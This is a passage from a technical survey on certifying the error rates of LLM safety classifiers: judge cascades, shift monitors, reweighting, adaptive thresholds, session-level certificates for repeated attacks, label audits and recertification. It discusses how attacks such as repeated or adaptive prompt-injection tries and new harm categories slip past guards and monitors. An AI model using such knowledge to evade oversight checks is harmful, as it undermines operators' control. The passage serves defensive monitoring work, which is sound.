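\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.01} = 9.5\%.
$$

Certifying that at most 0.1% of allowed items are harmful takes 2,995 allowed items, none of them harmful. Certifying a miss rate of at most 10% directly takes 29 harmful items with no misses, and finding 29 in random traffic means labelling about 2,900 items if 1% of traffic is harmful. Both methods need about the same amount of labelling, but the direct method doesn't require knowing the prevalence.

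A cap on the harmful share of the whole allowed group also doesn't cap the share in each band. Suppose the system allows 9,000 items in one band, 0.1% of them harmful, and 500 in another, 5% of them harmful. The combined share is 0.36%, far below 2%, yet at the running example's costs a reviewer should see the 500. A cap on selective risk suits an operator who has promised a certain overall quality, but an operator who sets thresholds from costs needs a cap on each band.

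### Trust or Escalate: a certificate for a cascade

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) extends certified selective risk to a cascade of LLM judges. Each judge compares two texts and picks the better one, and the guarantee concerns how often a judge agrees with the human majority. If even the last and strongest model is unsure, the system gives no verdict.

The operator chooses a target, such as 85% agreement, and a failure probability $\delta$. The procedure sets the first judge's threshold by fixed-sequence testing. It starts from a very high confidence and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound on the disagreement rate among the pairs the judge would decide. The starting threshold must leave enough pairs to test. With a 10% cap on disagreement and $\delta = 0.1$, a threshold that leaves fewer than 22 pairs fails even if the judge is right about all of them.

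The next judge goes through the same test on the pairs that the first one escalated. With three judges, each test uses $\delta/3$, so all three bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Strictly, each judge should have its own set of labels, because the first judge's threshold depends partly on labels that the second test reuses.

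The guarantee holds for any confidence measure, but a better measure lets the judges decide more pairs. Jung and colleagues show a model a few examples of one annotator's choices and ask it to predict that annotator's verdict. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. On one benchmark, this lowered GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095.

They then tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on conversations from Chatbot Arena, with 500 calibration labels and a target of 85% agreement. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits:

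| Method | Pairs decided | Splits that met the target |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 0.85 | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold that met the target on the labels | 61% | 54% |
| Certified cascade | 63% | 91% |

The second method failed because GPT-4 is overconfident. The third had no safety margin and missed the target on nearly half of the splits. The certified cascade met the target slightly more often than the guaranteed 90%. It decided as many pairs as the third method, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those decisions.

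The cascade can cost more than asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With five simulated annotators, its API cost was 2.85 times as high. With one, it was 0.66 times as high, and the cascade still decided 61% of pairs.

Jung and colleagues also calibrated the cascade on responses from some chat models and tested it on responses from others. It still met its target on more than 90% of splits, although the theorem doesn't cover this case. At the 85% target, it decided 55% of pairs.

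The pairs without a verdict were also harder for people. Annotators agreed with their majority 82% of the time on those pairs, compared with 90% on the rest.

A guard cascade could use the same procedure with safety labels, with separate tests for allowed and blocked items. It would need more data, because safety targets are stricter than 85% agreement. To certify an error rate of at most 1% for each of three guards with 95% confidence overall, each guard must decide 408 labelled items without an error.

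In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) let each model in a chain reject a query for the whole chain, as well as accept its own answer or delegate to a larger model. In a moderation system, a small guard could use this option to send a very ambiguous case straight to a person without running every larger guard first. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the chain cut the error rate of Llama 3 405B by 30% while rejecting 20% of queries. But the method estimates its error rate from the models' recalibrated confidence instead of from labels, so the estimate is only as good as the calibration. Zellinger and Thomson suggest using SGR to add a guarantee.

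### Choosing a certificate

The label counts below assume 95% confidence and no errors in the sample.

| Certificate | What it bounds | Labelled data | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Wrong decisions among all items | The training sample (PAC-Bayes) or random held-out items | Comparing classifiers on similar traffic |
| Brier risk | Average squared error of the scores | As above | Ruling out a guard with very poor probabilities |
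| Miss rate | Harmful items let through, among harmful items | 299 harmful items for a 1% cap | Setting a blocking threshold for grave harms |
| Harm rate by score band | Harmful items in each band | 263 items per band for a 2% cap with ten bands | Allowing, blocking or escalating according to costs |
| Venn–Abers range | No bound for a particular sample; one end is calibrated on average | A calibration set with many items near the thresholds | Repairing scores before applying cost thresholds |
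| Selective risk | Errors among the items decided automatically | 299 such items for a 1% cap at one preset threshold | Deciding how much traffic to automate |

An operator that handles both grave and ordinary harms will probably want a miss-rate certificate for the grave harms and score bands for the ordinary ones. The Bonferroni correction also applies across certificates. To claim three certificates together with 95% confidence, the operator needs 408 harmful items instead of 299 for a 1% cap on the miss rate.

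## When a certificate stops holding

A certificate covers future traffic only if that traffic resembles the labelled sample, the labelled items are independent of one another, and the labels are right. Any of these assumptions can fail without a visible error. An operator can detect large changes in traffic by monitoring the classifier's scores, but not rare new attacks, and most remedies need fresh labels. The operator therefore has to keep labelling a random sample of the items it allows, and decide in advance what to do if that sample contains too much harmful content.

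### When the traffic changes

A new generator, system prompt, language or user group changes the traffic that a certificate covers, and a guard's calibration can differ greatly between response models. Lamb and colleagues say that recomputing the certificate for an existing adapter takes one pass over a labelled sample of the new traffic. If a change of generator is planned, the operator can run the new one on logged prompts, label some of its responses and compute the bound before launch. Users may write different prompts for the new generator, so the operator has to check the bound again after launch.

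Unplanned changes may show up in the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a common monitor on four classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. At every cutoff, it calculates the share of scores below the cutoff in each set, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares passes a limit. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average.

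Real changes are rarely so abrupt. An alarm also doesn't show that the error rate has risen, because more varied harmless traffic can set off the monitor too. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and longer conversations into one classifier's harmless traffic, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

The share of traffic that the guard blocks is a worse signal. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that the guard allows the harm it misses, so the number of blocks doesn't change. They train probes on the guard's internal state to estimate whether each verdict contradicts the operator's policy, and their monitor counts the doubtful verdicts. They tested it by adding one new category of harm at a time to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3 and gradually raising its share to 30%. The monitor caught all 100 of these campaigns, typically once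 the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic, but it raised false alarms on 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A test on the scores alone also caught all 100, typically at 13.4%, with no false alarms. Both would probably miss an attack that makes up one item in 1,000.

Estimates of whether a verdict is right can't replace labels either. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best model for making these estimates had an ECE of 0.206 on datasets unlike its training data, although the estimates still ranked verdicts well. An operator can use the estimates to choose which items to label, but not to calculate a new error rate.

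### Reweighting the old labels

If the new traffic is only a different mix of familiar items, the operator can reuse its old labels. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each old item a weight equal to how much more common such items have become:

$$
w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.
$$

Suppose a classifier is tested on 300 harmful items and misses 3 of the 270 in English and 3 of the 30 in Spanish, for a miss rate of 2%. If Spanish grows from 10% to 50% of harmful traffic, each Spanish item gets a weight of 5 and each English item 0.56, and the weighted miss rate is 5.6%. This estimate is less certain than one from 300 equally weighted items, because 30 items now carry half the weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is 108.

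Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, name two conditions for reweighting the old sample. The same item must still get the same label, and the operator must know the weights or estimate them very accurately. A policy change breaks the first condition. Reweighting cannot account for a kind of attack that is absent from the old sample, because there is no old item to give more weight to.

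The weights can also go wrong without warning. Leong trained a logistic regression on the guard's internal representations to tell old items from new ones, and converted its output into weights between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly, so every old item got the same minimum weight and the weighting corrected nothing. When Leong compressed the representations to 32 dimensions, the weights differed again. The method gives each prompt a set of plausible labels, and on public jailbreaks the share of Llama Guard's sets that contained the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, against a target of 90%. But all the old items were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which is a bigger change than reweighting allows for, so the result doesn't restore a guarantee. An operator can at least detect equal weights, because the effective sample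 size then equals the actual one, even after a clear change in the prompts.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Gibbs and Candès propose a method, adaptive conformal inference, that assumes nothing about the traffic. It moves the threshold after every labelled item. To control misses, let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the share of past harmful items that would fall below the current threshold. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the guard missed the latest harmful item and 0 if it caught it. Then

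$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).
$$

With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and a catch raises it by 0.00025, so 19 catches offset one miss. If $\alpha_t$ starts at the target, the observed miss rate over $T$ harmful items differs from 5% by at most $191/T$. This bound is 19 percentage points after 1,000 items and 1.9 after 10,000.

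The guarantee holds even if attackers choose the items, because the guard blocks everything once $\alpha_t$ falls below zero. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a guard that misses many attacks one week can still meet it by blocking too much the next. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods.

A bigger obstacle in moderation is that the rule needs labels for harmful items the guard allowed. If the operator labels only flagged items, the rule records no misses and keeps loosening the threshold.

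### Testing whether the risk has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for a harmful change directly and ignore changes that don't affect performance. From the original labelled sample, they compute an upper bound $U$ on the original risk. From labelled live items, they compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the average risk since launch, and this bound holds at all times simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when

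$$
L_t > U + \varepsilon,
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator tolerates. If the average risk never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most $\delta$, however often the operator looks. The traffic may drift in any way, but the items must be independent and the loss must have a maximum. The test therefore works for error rates and the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score.

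The certificate may have stopped holding even if the test raises no alarm, because the test limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of missing a real change. The average error rate since launch is also slow to reflect a change. If the error rate is 2% for 10,000 labelled items and then jumps to 10%, the average passes 5% only after another 6,000 items. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, which finds changes sooner. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

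Labels from another model can make the test faster. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model's labels with a few true ones. Suppose an LLM labels 15,000 allowed items and marks 1% as harmful. On another 1,000 random items, the LLM marks 8 as harmful and people mark 14. The difference is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, so the corrected estimate is 1.6%. This estimate is unbiased even if the LLM labels poorly, but poor labels make it less precise.

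In their test on a question-answering model, each step provided one true label and 15 machine labels. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at about step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With the strongest labelling model, the alarm came at step 450 on average. The gain is modest, but the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the labelling model. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses no true labels, but Zhang and colleagues object that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to check.

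### Users who try again

A 2% miss rate on random harmful traffic is not the chance that a persistent user gets through. If tries were independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ passes would be

$$
1 - 0.98^k,
$$

or about 10% after 5 tries, 33% after 20 and 87% after 100. To keep the chance below 2% over 20 such tries, the single-try miss rate would have to be about 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 harmful test items without a miss to certify.

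In practice, repeated tries aren't independent. A guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block every exact repeat of a request it has already blocked. If 2% of requests always pass and the others never do, 20 tries at the same request are no more likely to succeed than one. But users learn from refusals, so their later tries may succeed more often than the first.

Jawad and colleagues measured repeated attempts on BIPIA, counting an attack as successful if any of up to 100 tries passed. The prompt that CRISP had certified at a 10% cap missed 2% of single attacks in the ordinary test and at most 7% with 100 tries. If the tries were independent, the second figure would be 87%. A prompt from the ordinary optimizer GEPA missed 33% of single attacks and 80% with 100 tries. The certificate covers neither result, and attackers who adapt to the guard more cleverly could succeed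 more often.

Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the standard method requires new traffic to be independent of the calibration data. Here it isn't, because users are reacting to a threshold that the operator set using that data.

An operator can instead certify whole sessions. Each tester gets 20 tries at one goal, and the guard fails the session if any try gets past it. If the guard fails none of 299 independent sessions, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that it would fail at most 1% of such sessions. The claim holds only for users as skilled as the testers, and only if the live system also stops each user after 20 tries across all their accounts.

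### Items that come in clusters

Ten messages from one conversation provide less evidence than ten messages from different people, because the guard tends to get them all right or all wrong. The usual approximation for clusters of $m$ items is

$$
n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},
$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two items in the same cluster. Suppose the guard misses none of 300 harmful items, which come from 30 conversations of ten:

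| Correlation | Effective number of items | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

An operator can detect clustering by checking whether misses concentrate in a few conversations, accounts or attack templates. This sample has no misses to check, so the operator has to estimate the correlation from earlier data or make a cautious guess.

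The safest remedy is to make the cluster the unit of the certificate, as Schirmer and colleagues do by counting one outcome per conversation. The operator could also draw one item at random from each conversation, an option that Rahman and colleagues mention for the fields of a tool call but did not use in their main results. The bound then describes the average conversation, so a long conversation counts no more than a short one. If one person started hundreds of the conversations, those are not independent either, and the account is the better unit.

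### Labels that people dispute

A certificate bounds how often the guard disagrees with the labels, so it bounds harm only as far as the labels identify harm. Lamb and colleagues assume that every item has one correct label, but labellers often disagree about safety data. Sandoval and Topcu found that the labels of an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, matched the human labels on 92% of the items in PKU-SafeRLHF (kappa 0.84) and 93% in WildGuardMix (kappa 0.77), both public datasets.

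Suppose an operator certifies an error rate of at most 5% against the judge's labels. If the judge disagrees with people on 8% of items, the guard's error rate against human labels could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Sandoval and Topcu's results show that the choice of labels matters in practice. When they used their probes to reverse verdicts that were probably wrong, agreement with the judge rose in all six combinations of guard and dataset, but agreement with the human labels rose in only four.

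Miss rates are even more sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose labellers overlook 10% of harmful items, and the guard misses the same ones because it learned from similar labels. Those items never enter the harmful sample, so the true miss rate could be 10.9% when the certified rate is 1%. Labelling harmless items as harmful matters most when harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 items are harmful and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones, they add 99 items to the harmful sample. A guard that correctly allows those 99 appears to miss about half of all harmful items.

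An operator can measure how often labelers disagree by having a second person label every item marked harmful and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the first label. It can then compute the bound twice, once counting disputed items as harmful and once as harmless. If only one bound meets the cap, the operator has to settle what the policy means before it can certify the classifier.

### Groups that an average hides

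Suppose 1,000 items have a score of 0.7, and 700 of them are harmful. The score is perfectly calibrated overall. But 72% of the 900 items in the majority dialect are harmful, compared with 52% of the 100 items in another dialect. With the running example's threshold of 0.6, the system blocks all 1,000. It should send the 100 to a reviewer, because nearly half of them are harmless. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure, an average pass rate for harmless items, has the same weakness because it can hide unequal error rates across user groups.

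Group-wise calibration fits a separate correction for each dialect, language or topic. Certifying every group separately takes many more labelled items. With ten score bands and a 2% cap, an operator needs 263 labelled items per band, none of them harmful. For ten groups with ten bands each, the Bonferroni correction raises this to 377 per band, or 37,700 items in total if every band needs a test. Certifying a 1% cap on the miss rate takes 299 harmful items for all traffic together, but 528 for each of ten groups. If a group produces 2% of harmful items, a random sample would need about 26,000 harmful items to include 528 from that group, so the operator has to sample each group separately.

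A simpler correction is to fit Platt scaling with one slope for all groups and a separate constant for each, which adds one number per group. This corrects the scores but doesn't provide a certified error bound. Groups too small for their own bound have to share one, as credentials did in the tool-call certificates.

Recalibration may also not be enough if different features signal harm in different groups. Sandoval and Topcu split items by the guard's own verdict, which requires no information about users. Separate probes for allowed and blocked items did better than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons. Recalibrating each probe separately as well changed average agreement by less than 0.03 percentage points.

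### Auditing what the system allows

Reviews of flagged items alone reveal no misses, so the operator has to audit allowed traffic as well. Suppose the system allows a million items a week and 0.1% of them are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful items. The operator can find more by sampling high-scoring items more heavily:

| Score of allowed items | Items | Harmful | Random sample | Harmful found | Weighted sample | Harmful found |
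|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.001 | 900,000 | 180 | 9,000 | 1.8 | 6,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.001–0.005 | 80,000 | 320 | 800 | 3.2 | 2,500 | 10 |
| 0.005–0.02 | 20,000 | 500 | 200 | 5 | 1,500 | 37.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 48.7 |

Each harmful item found must then be weighted by the number of items it represents. In the lowest band, one labelled item represents 900,000/6,000, or 150 items. In the other two bands, it represents 32 and about 13. If the audit finds 1, 10 and 38 harmful items in the three bands, the estimated total of missed harmful items is 150 + 320 + 507 = 977. If reviewers also confirmed 9,000 harmful items among those flagged that week, the miss rate is about 977/9,977, or 9.8%.

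The weighted sample finds five times as many harmful items, which helps with recalibration. It improves the estimate of the total less, reducing the standard error from 316 to 209 items, the same reduction a random sample of 23,000 would give. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lowest band, where each harmful item found adds 150 to the estimated total. The operator must not skip that band, because it contains the harmful items that the guard was most confident were safe.

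The random sample gives a tighter bound in this example. Ten harmful items in 10,000 give a 95% upper bound of about 1,700 harmful items a week. Adding up separate Clopper–Pearson bounds for the three bands gives about 2,200, because each needs a higher confidence level. An operator that also wants training data could use a random sample for the bound and label extra high-scoring items for training.

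The system should choose audit items at random as it makes each decision, and record each item's score and chance of selection. Reviewers should get these items in their normal queue, without the guard's verdict. Labelling 10,000 items at one minute each takes about 167 hours. Machine labels with Zhang and colleagues' correction can reduce that time, provided the human-labelled items remain a random sample.

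### Recertification

The operator should decide beforehand which events suspend a certificate:

| Trigger | What to recompute | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New generator, system prompt or sampling settings | Calibration and bounds for responses | Keep the old version live, or review more responses |
| New guard version or policy text | Calibration, thresholds and all bounds | Keep the old guard and policy in use |
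| New language or user group | Calibration and bounds for that group | Review more of the group's items |
| Alarm from a monitor | Prevalence and bounds, on newly labelled traffic | Allow fewer items without review |
| Too many misses in an audit, or a serious incident | Thresholds and bounds, after repairing the guard | Block the affected kind of request and limit retries |
| Expiry date | All bounds | Keep the current rule if recent audits are normal |

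The operator first estimates the new prevalence, then recalibrates the scores and sets the thresholds, and only then computes the bounds on labelled items not used in the earlier steps. If the new upper bound is below the cap, the operator can renew the certificate. If a lower bound is above the cap, the guard needs repair. If the cap lies between the two, the sample is too small to decide, and the temporary restrictions should stay until a larger planned sample is ready.

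Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar routine on simulated changes in traffic. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. The operator accepts the update if the share of harmful items caught falls by at most five percentage points and the false-alarm rate rises by at most five. After four failed attempts, the operator fine-tunes the guard itself. The routine repaired 79 of 100 episodes without fine-tuning, with a median of 600 labels per episode. Thirteen episodes remained unrepaired even when the refitting used all the available data.

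Passing this test provides less assurance than a certificate. The measured share of harmful items caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so a guard could meet a five-point tolerance by luck. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more harmful items than before. An operator that needs a guarantee should compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on fresh items after the repair.

Certificates repeated over time need the Bonferroni correction too. Suppose an operator certifies each quarter that a classifier's miss rate is at most 1%. To claim with 95% confidence that 20 such certificates all hold, the operator needs to test 597 harmful items without a miss each quarter, instead of 299.

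Alarms should not be the only trigger for an audit. After each successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new kind of attack to the traffic that their monitor treats as normal. In two of their five series of attacks, a later attack never set off the alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, and so no labels to show whether the attack had done harm.
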